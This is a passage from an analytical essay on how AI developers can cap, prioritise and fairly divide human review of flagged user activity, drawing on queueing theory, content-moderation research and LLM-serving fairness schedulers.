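Developers already use caps of this kind for computing. Anthropic lets customers who can wait for answers send requests in large batches, but each customer can have only 200,000 to 500,000 of these requests in the queue at once, depending on their tier. A request counts toward the cap until the model has processed it. OpenAI similarly caps the amount of text in unfinished batch jobs. When the servers are slow, customers can submit less. An open-case cap likewise reduces how much users can submit when reviewers are slow, although the numbers are far smaller.

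The figure of four reviews an hour assumes that the user stops as soon as the second case opens, but flags can arrive late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents are following their instructions properly. It works asynchronously, so an agent may have completed an action before the system raises a concern. Suppose a user with one open case has three tasks running, and monitoring flags all three. The user now has four open cases under a cap of two. More generally, if a user can run $M$ tasks at once and each produces at most one case, the number of open cases can reach $K - 1 + M$ under a cap of $K$. Adding a task cap to the open-case cap limits this overshoot. In this example the user could take up more than four reviews an hour, but never more than eight on average.

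Fast automated traffic can also overshoot the cap, and the overshoot grows with the time the software takes to flag a request. If a customer sends 4,000 requests a minute and a flag takes five minutes to appear, another 20,000 requests will have gone through by then, enough for 20 more flags if one request in 1,000 is flagged.

Late flags can also be unfair to the user. The networking textbook advises against discarding packets for exceeding a limit once they are deep inside the network, because congestion may have bunched up packets that the sender spaced properly. Flagged cases can bunch up too. If a developer runs a new classifier over a week of stored conversations, a user who had one doubtful exchange a day might suddenly have seven open cases. The developer could combine them into a single case, or not count cases from such a search toward the limit.

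A larger problem is that a limit on each user doesn't limit the total. If 500 users each keep two cases open, the backlog is 1,000 cases, and a team that finishes 50 an hour needs 20 hours to clear it. Nobody has an unfair share, since each user gets only one review every ten hours, but every new case waits 20 hours. Those 500 users are only one in 400 of the 200,000 in the earlier example. Token buckets have the same limitation, because $N$ senders with their own buckets can together send $N$ times the rate and burst of one sender.

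Little's law also gives how many users the team can handle at their caps. To finish 50 cases an hour and decide each in half an hour on average, the team can have only 25 open at a time. Twelve users with two open cases each would account for nearly all of them. Lowering the cap from two to one would let the team handle 25 users at their caps, but a single mistaken flag would then fill a user's cap. The developer therefore also needs rules for the whole queue to determine which flagged cases go to a person.

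### What happens when the cap is full

If further cases were kept out of the queue once a user reached the cap, someone planning an attack could first send two messages that look alarming but turn out to be harmless. While those awaited review, no reviewer would see the real plan. Making further cases wait until the first two are decided would be only a little better, since the delay could be half an hour or, in the overloaded example, 20 hours.

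When a user reaches the cap on open cases, the system should therefore pause their new activity to limit future flags, but it should always send new severe flags to a reviewer. For example, if the cap is two and the software finds a credible threat of violence from a user who already has two open cases, the new case should go to reviewers at once. The user then has three open cases and stays paused until fewer than two remain open. A less serious flag could be added to one of the existing cases so that the reviewer sees everything together.

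The pause can follow Google's rule for Jules, under which a user who reaches a limit can't start another task but can still manage existing ones. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change may do more damage than letting it finish or reverse the change. But if the flag concerns the agent's current task, letting it continue may be more dangerous, so the developer has to decide whether to stop running tasks separately from setting the cap.

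Any pause would be wrong for some users. Cutting someone off during a conversation about suicide because two of their earlier conversations await review could do far more harm than adding a few cases to the review queue.

OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity that passes certain thresholds. This policy, described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, covers models that the company rates as high or critical risk for hacking. The company acknowledges that the limits sometimes affect legitimate security work. Customers who think they lost access by mistake can contact support if they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

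This affects the user much as an open-case cap would, but the trigger is different. OpenAI acts on how much suspicious activity it detects and doesn't mention the number of undecided cases or the length of the queue. The seven-day period also suggests that access can return on a schedule. Under an open-case cap, access would return as soon as a reviewer had decided enough cases, which might take twenty minutes. That would be much better for a legitimate user if reviewers were keeping up.

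Not all of OpenAI's restrictions are temporary. Its safety checks for GPT-5, which focus on biology and chemistry, can block an individual end user after a high-confidence violation, and OpenAI says it can't currently unblock users. Blocking would be far too severe for a user who has reached the cap, since that means only that two of their cases are undecided. The same checks can also take the milder step of delaying a response until further checks have run. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and an earlier version from June 2026 also referred to account-level checks. A developer could use such delays when a user is close to the cap. They would take computing time instead of reviewers' time, but would slow the user only slightly.

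It also matters who can end the pause. When OpenAI's monitoring finds that an agent may have misread its instructions, it can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they wanted. They can sometimes then let the agent continue. This takes the user's time but none of the developer's review capacity. It makes sense for questions the user can answer, such as whether an agent deleted the right files. It wouldn't work for suspected misuse, because the suspected user could lift the pause.

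OpenAI's API has no general way to resume a conversation that this monitoring has stopped. OpenAI also warns that a successful block doesn't prove that the work has stopped, since an agent's tools may run on the customer's own systems. A developer that pauses a user over an open case therefore can't assume that the activity has stopped, which is another reason to admit severe cases to human review immediately.

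### Organisations and their end users

So far we have treated a user as one person or one company, but API customers often serve many people of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI both set their API limits per organisation, and OpenAI states that its limits don't apply to individual users. Limiting whole organisations makes sense for computing load, because the organisation pays for it, but it could do serious harm if applied to open cases.

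Suppose an organisation runs a writing app with 10,000 active users, and each user produces one flagged case every 1,000 hours, for a total of ten cases an hour. If each case takes half an hour to decide, the organisation has five open cases on average. A cap of two open cases per organisation would therefore keep the whole app paused most of the time, even though hardly any users ever have two cases open at once.

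OpenAI's *safety identifiers* offer a way around this. A customer can attach to each request a stable code that identifies the end user without naming them. In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI can then restrict only that person, but it may cut off the entire organisation if the customer sends no identifiers. An open-case cap could use the same codes, allowing, say, two open cases for each end user and 20 for the organisation as a whole. Anthropic already lets customers divide their usage limits in a similar way. A customer with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute can restrict one workspace to 30,000, and the overall limit applies even if the workspaces' limits add up to more.

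The weakness is that the customer supplies the codes. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and they don't carry over automatically between its APIs. A careless customer may give everyone the same code, and a dishonest one could invent a new code whenever the old one reaches its cap. The organisation's own cap would still limit a customer that did this.

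## Deciding which flagged cases a person reviews

Per-user caps don't limit the total backlog, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing which cases from the whole queue a person reads. Without one, some cases go unread only because they arrived late, or reviewers rush through all of them.

Hiring doesn't remove the need for such a rule. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito treats the load on reviewers as the number of cases times the reviewer time each one needs. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the team postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. The 30% rate is an assumption, and flags at an AI developer may grow faster or slower. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners, after promotions that left them fewer hours per application, searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

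### Why a fixed threshold fails

The simplest rule sends a case to a person if its risk score is above a fixed threshold. Suppose software flags 200 cases an hour, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 sends 40 cases an hour to the team of ten, which can review 50. If flags double, the team receives 80 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 30 every hour. If flags fall to 100 an hour overnight, the team receives 20, so reviewers are idle more than half the time while cases that scored 0.7 go unread.

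*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. A common approach there sets two thresholds for the average harm of a type of post. Software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. This rule ignores the review queue and how much posts of the same type vary. If posts of a borderline type are all much alike, reviewers learn little by reading each one. They may correct more mistakes in a type that is harmful on average but varies widely.

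### Weighing a review against the delay it causes

Lykouris and Weng's alternative is an algorithm called BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay). Software can recognise a post's type, but not whether that particular post is harmful. For each type $k$ it compares the expected loss per period from leaving a post up with the expected loss from taking it down, and chooses the smaller, $r_k$. If people go on viewing such posts for $\ell_k$ periods, leaving one to the machine costs $r_k\ell_k$ on average. BACID sends the post to a person if

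$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, which serves as an estimate of the delay that one more would cause. A larger $\beta$ lets more posts in. The recommended value is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ the longest lifetime.

With four types and lifetimes of 100 periods, $\beta$ is 1/20. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post or removing a harmless one counts as a loss of one unit per period. If half the posts of some type are harmful, $r_k$ is 0.5 and the left side is 2.5, so BACID admits another post when at most two of that type are waiting. If 95% are harmful, the machine removes them all and is wrong 5% of the time, so $r_k$ is 0.05 and the left side is 0.25. BACID then admits a post only when none of that type is waiting. Reviewers see the posts that the machine is most likely to get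 wrong, which may not be the most harmful ones.

That makes sense on a social network, where removing a post ends most of the harm. It would be a serious mistake for the Florida murder threats, because even with a certain classification, software could have closed the account but could not have judged whether to call the FBI. An AI developer that adopted BACID would have to count everything that only a person can do about a case as part of the loss from leaving it to software.

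When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the type of case with the largest $\mu_k Q_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the rate at which a reviewer finishes cases of that type and $Q_k$ is the number waiting, and takes the oldest one. For example, three waiting cases that take five minutes each (12 an hour, so 3 × 12 = 36) would come before ten that take twenty minutes each (3 an hour, so 10 × 3 = 30). Harm affects this choice only indirectly, because BACID lets longer queues form for types on which the machine's mistakes do more harm.

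BACID needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, since the queues get longer when either goes wrong. To judge how well it does, Lykouris and Weng calculate its *regret*, which is its average loss per period minus that of an idealised planner who knows arrivals and staffing in advance and whose admitted posts get an immediate review. They prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{w}{\beta} + K r_{\max}\left(\beta\, r_{\max}\,\ell_{\max} + 1\right)$$

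where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the expected harm or benefit of a post per period, and $w$ is the number of periods over which the planner may spread the work. The term $w/\beta$ covers posts that nobody reviews and the rest covers waiting. Raising $\beta$ reduces one and increases the other, and the recommended value balances them so that the bound grows with $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$.

Leaving every decision to the machine, or every decision to people, can do much worse than BACID. In Lykouris and Weng's example, one post arrives each period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. Machine-only moderation has a regret of at least $r\ell/2$, because it doesn't use reviewers who could have handled half the posts. Human-only moderation has a regret of at least $r\ell/6$, because the queue grows so long that people have stopped viewing posts by the time they are reviewed. If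 lifetimes become 100 times longer, both of these lower bounds grow a hundredfold, while BACID's bound grows about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that in some settings the regret of any fixed, non-random rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the lifetime.

Another simulation alternated the team between nine reviewers and two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while a rule that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing did much worse because it ignored the actual queue.

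These results assume that a reviewer always discovers how harmful a post is and reverses any mistake. Safety reviewers often can't, because they have only the text. If reviewers corrected only 70% of the machine's mistakes and made none of their own, a review would be worth 30% less and BACID should admit fewer cases. If hurried reviewers also introduced mistakes, some reviews would do more harm than good.

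BACID also underestimates delay when there are many types. With 1,000 types and one case of each waiting, it would count only one case ahead of each new one, even though 1,000 are waiting. Lykouris and Weng address this by counting together all types that take about the same time to review. An AI developer might also count together cases that need the same specialists.

### When the classifier becomes less reliable

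In BACID the machine's error rates stay the same. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev let them change, as they might when people find a new way to phrase forbidden requests. Each case has a risk score $s$, and the classifier is in a reliability state $\theta$, where a higher $\theta$ means that it makes costlier mistakes at the same score. With $q$ cases waiting or under review, the best policy sends a new case to a person if

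$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \ge c_h + \Delta V(q,\theta)$$

The left side is the expected cost of leaving the case to the machine. On the right, $c_h$ is the cost of the review itself, and $\Delta V$ is the future cost of making the queue one case longer.

Their simulation sets the machine's cost at $50s^2$ normally and $100s^2$ when the classifier is unreliable, with a review cost of 2. If one more case in the queue adds 6 to future costs, the normal threshold is 0.40, because $50 \times 0.40^2 = 8$, the sum of the review and queue costs. If the backlog grows until one more case adds 16, the threshold rises to 0.60. If the classifier becomes unreliable while the queue cost stays at 6, the threshold falls to about 0.28 and more cases go to people. But an unreliable classifier also means more referrals to come, so the queue cost should rise too. If it rises from 6 to 14, the threshold returns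 to 0.40, and any further increase pushes it higher.

Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove a similar result for AI answers that a system can pass to human experts. The claim that the threshold falls when the classifier gets worse is weaker, because it assumes that the machine's expected cost rises by at least as much as the queue cost at every risk score. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a case with a score of zero has no machine cost in either state, so the assumption would hold only if the queue cost didn't rise at all. The simulated threshold fell anyway. A developer should treat the claim as plausible and test it with its own costs.

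The paper's last theorem concerns cases too risky for the machine ever to decide. If these arrive faster on average than reviewers can finish them, either the queue grows without limit or the machine decides some of them. Suppose 40 cases an hour are above the safety limit in normal conditions and 100 when the classifier is unreliable. The team of ten can finish 50 an hour, so it can keep up only if the classifier is unreliable less than a sixth of the time. If it is unreliable more often than that, no threshold can help, and the company has to add reviewers or reduce the activity that produces these cases, for instance with per-user limits.

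Staying within that boundary guarantees only that the average queue is finite. If the classifier were unreliable for six hours, it would leave a backlog of 300 cases. A new case would then wait about six hours, and clearing the backlog would take another thirty hours.

In the simulation, ten cases arrive each minute and five reviewers can finish six (the paper gives 7.5, but five times 1.2 is six). The best policy's total cost is 55% lower than that of a fixed threshold. This comparison overstates the policy's advantage, because the average queue under the fixed threshold was only 0.22 cases. If that figure includes cases under review, as the model's definition does, the reviewers had almost nothing to do. A better baseline is a policy that responds to the queue but ignores the classifier's reliability, which achieved nearly all of the reduction. Taking reliability into account cut the total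 cost by another 3.5% and severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

The model also assumes that reviewers are never wrong and that the company always knows how reliable its classifier is. The second assumption is a strong one, because a company usually finds out that a classifier has got worse by having people check its decisions.

### Ranking by harm avoided per minute

Neither model includes a way to compare a long, serious case with several short ones. A simple method is to divide the harm a review is expected to prevent by the minutes it takes. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the case is real, times the harm if it is, times the chance that a review prevents it. For a case with a 10% chance of being real, a possible harm of 2,000 units and a 50% chance of prevention, this is 100 units, which is then divided by the review time.

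| Case | Expected harm avoided | Review time | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 20 minutes | 5 |
| B | 30 units | 5 minutes | 6 |
| C | 4 units | 4 minutes | 1 |

The order is B, A, C. B comes before A, even though A is much more serious. Suppose each minute of waiting reduces the harm a review can prevent by 1% of its initial amount. Reviewing B first delays A by five minutes and reduces the total harm prevented by 5 units, whereas reviewing A first delays B by twenty minutes and reduces it by 6. But if A is a threat that someone may carry out soon, and its rate is 3% a minute, reviewing B first reduces the total by 15 units, so A should go first. The ranking therefore needs an estimate of urgency as well as of harm.

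Queueing theorists call this the *cμ rule*. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) note in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that it is optimal when the cost of waiting grows steadily. The rule can fail when cases have a hard deadline. If all three cases become useless after twenty minutes, reviewing B and C avoids 34 units, while reviewing A alone avoids 100.

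The same score can determine which cases enter the queue. The cutoff should be roughly the harm that a minute of reviewer time could avoid elsewhere, so it should rise with the backlog. As an illustration, let the cutoff in units per minute be a tenth of the number of cases in the backlog:

| Backlog | Cutoff | Cases admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 1 | B, A and C |
| 15 cases | 1.5 | B and A |
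| 55 cases | 5.5 | B |
| 90 cases | 9 | None |

The first three backlogs are the averages for the team of ten at 40, 45 and 49 cases an hour, and 90 is the backlog after the three-hour burst. Because A takes so long to review, the rule turns it away at a backlog of 55 cases, even though it could do the most harm. A developer should therefore exempt credible threats of violence and similar cases from the cutoff and reserve enough reviewer time for them. The moving cutoff also rewards anyone who floods the queue, since a longer backlog makes their other cases less likely to be reviewed. Per-user caps limit how far one account can raise the cutoff.

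The estimates of harm are the weakest part of the method. Social networks can start from views. Gocmen and colleagues describe three rankings in use: by the probability that a post breaks the rules, by that probability multiplied by the post's recent views, and by that probability multiplied by its predicted future views. Private chatbot conversations have no audience, so AI developers can't use views this way. Naito objects more generally to rules that judge content, because an AI judge makes its own errors and a human judge takes up the time the rule is meant to save. Naito would instead count features such as length, which may predict how long a conversation takes to read but can't distinguish a threat from fiction.

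Sometimes it is better to wait until a post's harm becomes clearer. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers can handle only one post per period. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, then is equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units in each of the next four periods. The video ranks higher on both immediate harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10), so reviewers who follow the usual rankings always choose it, and the unreviewed texts do 10 units of harm per period. If reviewers instead wait one period and review only the videos that go on doing harm, they have time to review half the texts. The average harm is then 8 units per period, because each new video does 3 units and half the texts do 10.

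Gocmen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on real YouTube viewing histories with made-up violation probabilities. Their method reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6%, and could match the older rankings with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. An AI developer could likewise wait to see whether a strange conversation turns into a request for help with fraud, but it shouldn't wait if the next event might be irreversible.

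### What happens to cases nobody reviews

A case below the cutoff still needs an outcome. The comparison here is based on reasoning because there seem to be no published measurements of the drawbacks of these choices in safety review.

| Outcome without a review | Safety cost | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Real misuse goes ahead | None |
| Block | The user may rephrase or go elsewhere, and nobody warns a possible victim | Every false positive loses an answer or a task |
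| Hold | Low during the hold, then depends on what happens when it ends | A delay that grows with the backlog |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Misuse that the weaker model can support continues | Worse answers and some failed tasks |
| Review a random sample | Most individual cases stay unread, and the sample takes time from ranked cases | Strangers read some harmless conversations |

If reviewers see 40 of 200 flagged cases an hour, 160 go unreviewed. Suppose 2% of those 160 are real misuse. Allowing them all lets through about three violations an hour, and blocking them all refuses about 157 legitimate requests. Blocking is better only if a missed violation does more than 49 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Instructions for making a pathogen could easily meet that threshold, but a rude joke would not, so the choice should depend on the type of case.

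If reviewers never have time for a held case, the hold must eventually end in permission or refusal. One way to settle which in advance is SARC's rule of denying an agent's action when no operator can respond in time. A hold is most useful for an action that can wait an hour, such as an agent's bulk deletion of files.

Answering with a weaker model is a compromise for requests that are dangerous only if the answer is very good. Someone who wants help with a difficult cyberattack gets less of it, while a student with an innocent question may hardly notice. This does little against fraud, since a weaker model can also write a convincing email. If a user has described a plan to kill someone, neither a weaker model nor a block protects the victim.

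### Learning what the rule misses

A company can review a random sample of cases alongside the other options. Only the random sample shows whether the system is right about cases it would otherwise allow or block without review. Without it, the company's review records contain only the cases its own rule selected, and a type of case that the rule wrongly classifies as harmless may never appear in them.

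Lykouris and Weng show how badly this can go in a version of BACID that has to learn how harmful each type is. It leans toward admitting unfamiliar types for review. In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people stop viewing videos much sooner. The algorithm admits some videos, but the text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach the videos. Without any review data on videos, the algorithm estimates that they do no harm on average and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos.

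Their solution is a separate queue for types of cases that the algorithm can't yet confidently classify as harmful or harmless. Reviewers take cases from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, which limits how much reviewer time it uses.

Saketos and colleagues address the same problem with a cautious estimate of accuracy. Their system generates 20 answers to each question and uses the level of agreement among them as a sign of confidence. It learns how accurate each level is from expert reviews, which it treats as always correct. It relies on a lower estimate of that accuracy rather than the average, because a few favourable early reviews could raise the average enough to stop reviews at that level, and the error would never be found. In a run of 100,000 questions, five correct answers out of five give a lower estimate of only 6%, and fifty out of fifty give 76%.

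Trusting a model's confidence without checking it led to poor decisions in their tests. On medical exam questions, when all 20 of a model's answers to a question agreed, the larger of two models was right 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. A rule that treated agreement as accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method.

Both methods direct reviews towards known categories with too little data, so neither would pick out a new kind of misuse that software files under a familiar, harmless category. A random sample could include it. If reviewers read 2% of the 160 unreviewed cases an hour, the sample would take about 38 minutes of the team's ten hours and cover about 540 of 27,000 cases in a week. Each violation found would represent about fifty, so four would suggest 200. If reviewers found none, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.6%, which still allows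 for about 150 violations a week. The sample can reveal a common mistake, but it gives any one dangerous case only a 2% chance of review.

Sampling flagged cases also can't reveal violations the classifiers missed. To find those, people would have to read some unflagged conversations, which is a greater intrusion on users who have given no cause for suspicion. A developer could start with test accounts whose violations it already knows about.

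A long backlog raises the cutoff and leaves more serious cases unread, so the sample results from a quieter week no longer apply. The developer should therefore keep a small part of the sample going when the team is busy, even though the team will be tempted to drop it first because most of the cases in it are harmless. The developer should also record the cutoff at the time of each decision so that it can tell which cases the results describe.

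## Dividing review capacity among users

When flagged cases arrive faster than the team can review them, the developer has to decide whose case to review next. Network engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1980s, and more recent research has adapted their methods to language models. That research is about dividing computing power, not reviewers' time, and the difference matters most when a review finds that the user did nothing wrong.

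### Four ways to divide fifty reviews

Suppose the team can finish 50 reviews an hour, and four users produce 5, 10, 30 and 60 flagged cases an hour.

| Rule | A (5 cases) | B (10) | C (30) | D (60) | Reviews done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 2.4 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 50 |
| Equal fixed quotas | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Max-min fairness | 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
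| Weighted shares, D counts double | 5 | 10 | 11.7 | 23.3 | 50 |

Under *first come, first served*, each user's share of the reviews matches their share of the cases. D takes up 57% of the team's time and could take more by producing more cases. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, objected to this method in networks because one fast sender can capture almost all of a link.

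A fixed quota of 12.5 reviews each limits D but wastes ten reviews an hour, because A and B don't need their full quotas and C and D can't use the remainder.

*Max-min fairness* redistributes the reviews some users don't need, so that no user can get more without taking from someone who has the same or less. The calculation starts with 12.5 reviews each. A needs only 5, which leaves 45 for the other three, or 15 each. B needs only 10, which leaves 35 for C and D, or 17.5 each. If D produced 120 cases an hour instead of 60, nobody else would lose a review.

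Demers and colleagues note that this definition assumes all users have equal rights to the resource. *Weighted shares* allow for unequal rights. If D counts double, D gets two-thirds of the 35 reviews left after A and B have what they need.

The example assumes that users want their cases reviewed. A customer whose agent is waiting for clearance does, as does someone who has appealed, but a fraudster would prefer that nobody read the other 42.5 cases. The developer therefore has to combine fair shares with an open-case cap, whose pauses slow D's activity until the cases fit D's share. Severe cases should still go to a reviewer at once, whatever the user's share.

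### How language-model services share computing power

A server can't tell how much work a request will take until the model has finished its answer. The Virtual Token Counter, introduced in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024), therefore counts the work as the server does it. Sheng and colleagues describe their paper as the first on fair serving of language models.

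1. Every client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a request, the system raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher already. If nobody is waiting, it uses the counter of the last client to leave the queue.
3. When the server has room, it takes the oldest request from the client with the lowest counter and adds the cost of the input text to that counter.
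4. Each time the model generates a token of output, the system adds the cost of that token. An output token costs twice as much as an input token in the experiments.

The second step prevents clients from saving up credit while they are idle. In a test without this step, a client that had been idle half the time received far more than an equal share once both clients overloaded the server.

Sheng and colleagues prove that two clients who always have requests waiting receive nearly equal service, however long they compete:

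$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L,\; w_q M)$$

Here $W_f$ and $W_g$ are the service that clients $f$ and $g$ receive in any period, $w_p$ and $w_q$ are the weights of an input and an output token, $L$ is the longest possible input, and $M$ is the number of tokens the server can hold at once. The counters of waiting clients never differ by more than the maximum on the right. The factor of two is needed because the counters can differ by that much in one direction at the start of the period and in the other direction at the end. For a server that holds 10,000 tokens, as in many of the experiments, the limit is 40,000 units of service, or about 52 requests with 256 input and 256 output tokens each.

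In another test, Sheng and colleagues replayed traffic from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, with 27 clients. A quota of five requests a minute per client cut the server's output to 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 with the counter. The quota kept clients more equal, but only by refusing requests that the server could have handled. With a quota of 30 a minute, output rose to 747 tokens a second, but the average gap between clients was larger than with the counter.

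Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, agree that fixed quotas waste capacity when demand is low. They also criticise the token counter, because two clients with equal token counts can differ greatly in how long they wait and how much they load the processors. Equinox gives each client two scores. The first combines tokens with waiting time, so the same tokens add less to the score of a client who has waited longer. The second reflects how intensively the client's requests use the hardware. The scheduler serves the client with the lowest weighted sum of the two.

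Equinox has to predict the length of each answer, and in tests the gap in service between clients depended heavily on the quality of the predictor. The largest gap was 1,505 units with the original counter. Adding a simple predictor to the counter raised it to 3,344, worse than the 1,864 under first come, first served, while a better predictor reduced it to 1,390. The full Equinox system reduced it to 866. Wei and colleagues also report 13% higher fairness across several serving systems, but they calculate that figure from the same combined score that Equinox is designed to equalise.

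Later work schedules whole agent tasks rather than single requests. *Justitia* (2025) estimates when each agent would finish if all agents shared the memory equally, and serves them in that order. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures delay by comparing the time an agent takes with the time it would take alone, allowing for how busy the system is. Its scheduler, Duru, favours agents that have fallen behind. Duru reduced this delay for the worst-served 1% of agents by 44% on average, while throughput stayed between 92% and 127% of the comparison system's.

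Lee and colleagues also found that admission control can hide unfairness. One existing system limited how many agents could run at once, which reduced interference between them, but the most delayed agents spent most of their time waiting to be admitted. A cap on open cases could have the same effect, because a developer that measured only time in the review queue would miss the time users spend paused.

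All of these systems divide computing power. The closest work on dividing people's time is *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022), which allocates content reviewers' hours among categories of harmful content and spreads the spare hours fairly in case the workload forecasts are wrong. No developer appears to have published a method for dividing reviewers' time among users.

### A counter in reviewer minutes

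A developer could adapt the Virtual Token Counter by giving each user a counter in minutes of reviewer time. When a reviewer is free, they take a case from the user with the lowest counter, and the system adds the minutes spent to that counter. Suppose one reviewer serves two users, one whose cases take 6 minutes and one whose cases take 24. The reviewer would do about four short cases for each long one, so each user would get about 24 minutes out of every 48. If the reviewer alternated between them instead, the user with the long cases would get 80% of the time.

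A review's length is known only when it ends. If the system waited until then to count the time against the user, ten reviewers who became free together could all take cases from the same user. The system should therefore count an estimate at the start, say 12 minutes, and correct it at the end, adding 8 minutes if the review took 20 or subtracting 7 if it took 5. A poor predictor worked badly in the Equinox tests, so the average time for each type of case may be a safer estimate than an elaborate forecast.

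Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers, already solves a similar problem. *KEP-1040*, a Kubernetes design document, describes a control server with a fixed number of "seats". Each request occupies one or more seats for a time that isn't known in advance. The server divides seats equally among queues instead of using true max-min fairness, so it sometimes credits a queue with more seats than the queue can fill. *KEP-1040* calls this unsatisfactory, but Kubernetes uses this method by default, which suggests that an approximate method can be good enough.

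The proof for the token counter also applies to reviewers. With ten reviewers and a maximum review time of one hour, two users who always have cases waiting can differ by at most 2 × 10 × 1 = 20 hours of reviewer time. Part of this gap is unavoidable unless reviewers stop cases partway through, because one user's cases may occupy all ten reviewers when the other user's first case arrives. Capping each user at two open cases would lower the limit to four hours.

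Deducting the actual minutes of review from a user's share is not always fair. Through no fault of the user, a review may take twice as long if the reviewer is new, or longer than usual if the conversation is in a language that few reviewers read well. The developer could instead deduct the usual time for that type of case, but this would deduct too little from users whose cases are more complicated.

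Another problem arises because most users rarely have a flagged case. The system gives each newcomer the lowest counter among the users already waiting. If newcomers' cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the lowest counter never rises, and a user with a higher one may wait indefinitely. Duru admits starved agents despite its normal limits once they have fallen far enough behind. A review queue could similarly give priority to any case that has waited longer than, say, four hours.

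### Who pays for a mistaken flag

Suppose the classifier mistakenly flags the recruiter who pasted in résumés ten times in a week, and each flag takes 12 minutes to review. If the developer counts all review time against the user, these errors add 120 minutes to the recruiter's counter and make any later cases wait longer. But if the developer doesn't count cleared cases, a user could occupy the whole team by sending fifty harmless but alarming-looking messages an hour, without raising their own counter.

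Counting only upheld flags against a user's limit leaves the same gap. It would also have little effect on serious violators, who usually lose their accounts. Minor violators would keep their accounts, but their next flags would move back in the queue, even though those flags are probably more likely than most to be real violations.

A partial refund is a compromise. If the developer refunds a fraction $r$ of the charge for cleared cases, a user whose flags are all mistaken can take up

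$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times as much reviewer time as a user who pays in full, because the system keeps their counters level.

| Refund for cleared cases | Recruiter's charge for the week | Time a user with only cleared cases can take, compared with one who pays in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | The same |
| Half | 60 minutes | Twice as much |
| 90% | 12 minutes | Ten times as much |
| All | 0 minutes | No limit |

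A small allowance would help people who are flagged only occasionally. The developer could refund the first 60 minutes a month in full and half of the rest. Someone with one or two mistaken flags would then lose no minutes, and the recruiter would lose 30. A person flooding the queue from one account would still get only about twice the normal share in the long run.

The developer could also count cases against a user's limit only when other people are waiting. Briscoe argues in *Flow Rate Fairness* that networks should hold users responsible for the congestion they cause, not for the amount they send. If two users produce 20 and 40 cases an hour and the team can review 50, a sixth of the cases are excess, so 3.3 of the first user's cases and 6.7 of the second's would count. If they produced half as many, none would count. A mistaken flag that an idle reviewer clears would not count under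 this rule. Neither would a deliberate false alarm sent while reviewers are idle, but it would do little harm because no one else would be waiting.

Some version of partial charging seems better than either extreme, provided the counter affects only the order of ordinary cases. Sheng and colleagues aimed to contain a client who sends too much without punishing them. A developer that treated a high counter as a sign of bad behaviour would turn its classifier's mistakes into evidence against the user. The developer should instead record the refunded minutes against the classifier that raised the flags, so that the team responsible can see how much reviewer time its errors take up. When an appeal succeeds, the refund should cover both the original review and the appeal.

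### Who counts as one user

Fair shares depend on what the system counts as a user. Suppose D opens six accounts and spreads the 60 cases evenly among them. The system now divides 50 reviews among nine accounts. A still gets 5, and each of the other eight gets about 5.6. D's six accounts together get almost 34 reviews, up from 17.5, while C drops from 17.5 to 5.6.

In 1989, Demers and colleagues found a drawback in every definition of a user they considered. Giving each sender an equal share leaves too little for a file server that legitimately sends a lot, and giving each program an equal share encourages people to start more programs. They chose to give each pair of sender and receiver an equal share, but admitted that a malicious sender could get more capacity by sending to many receivers.

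Briscoe considers such compromises hopeless and argues that fairness makes sense only between real-world entities such as people and businesses. Internet engineers replied in a Network Working Group document that rough equality between data flows was still an appropriate goal for simple traffic, though not the only possible one. Equality between accounts has a similar appeal for an AI developer because it is simple and doesn't require knowing who is behind each account. But the developer can't rely on it against anyone willing to open several accounts.

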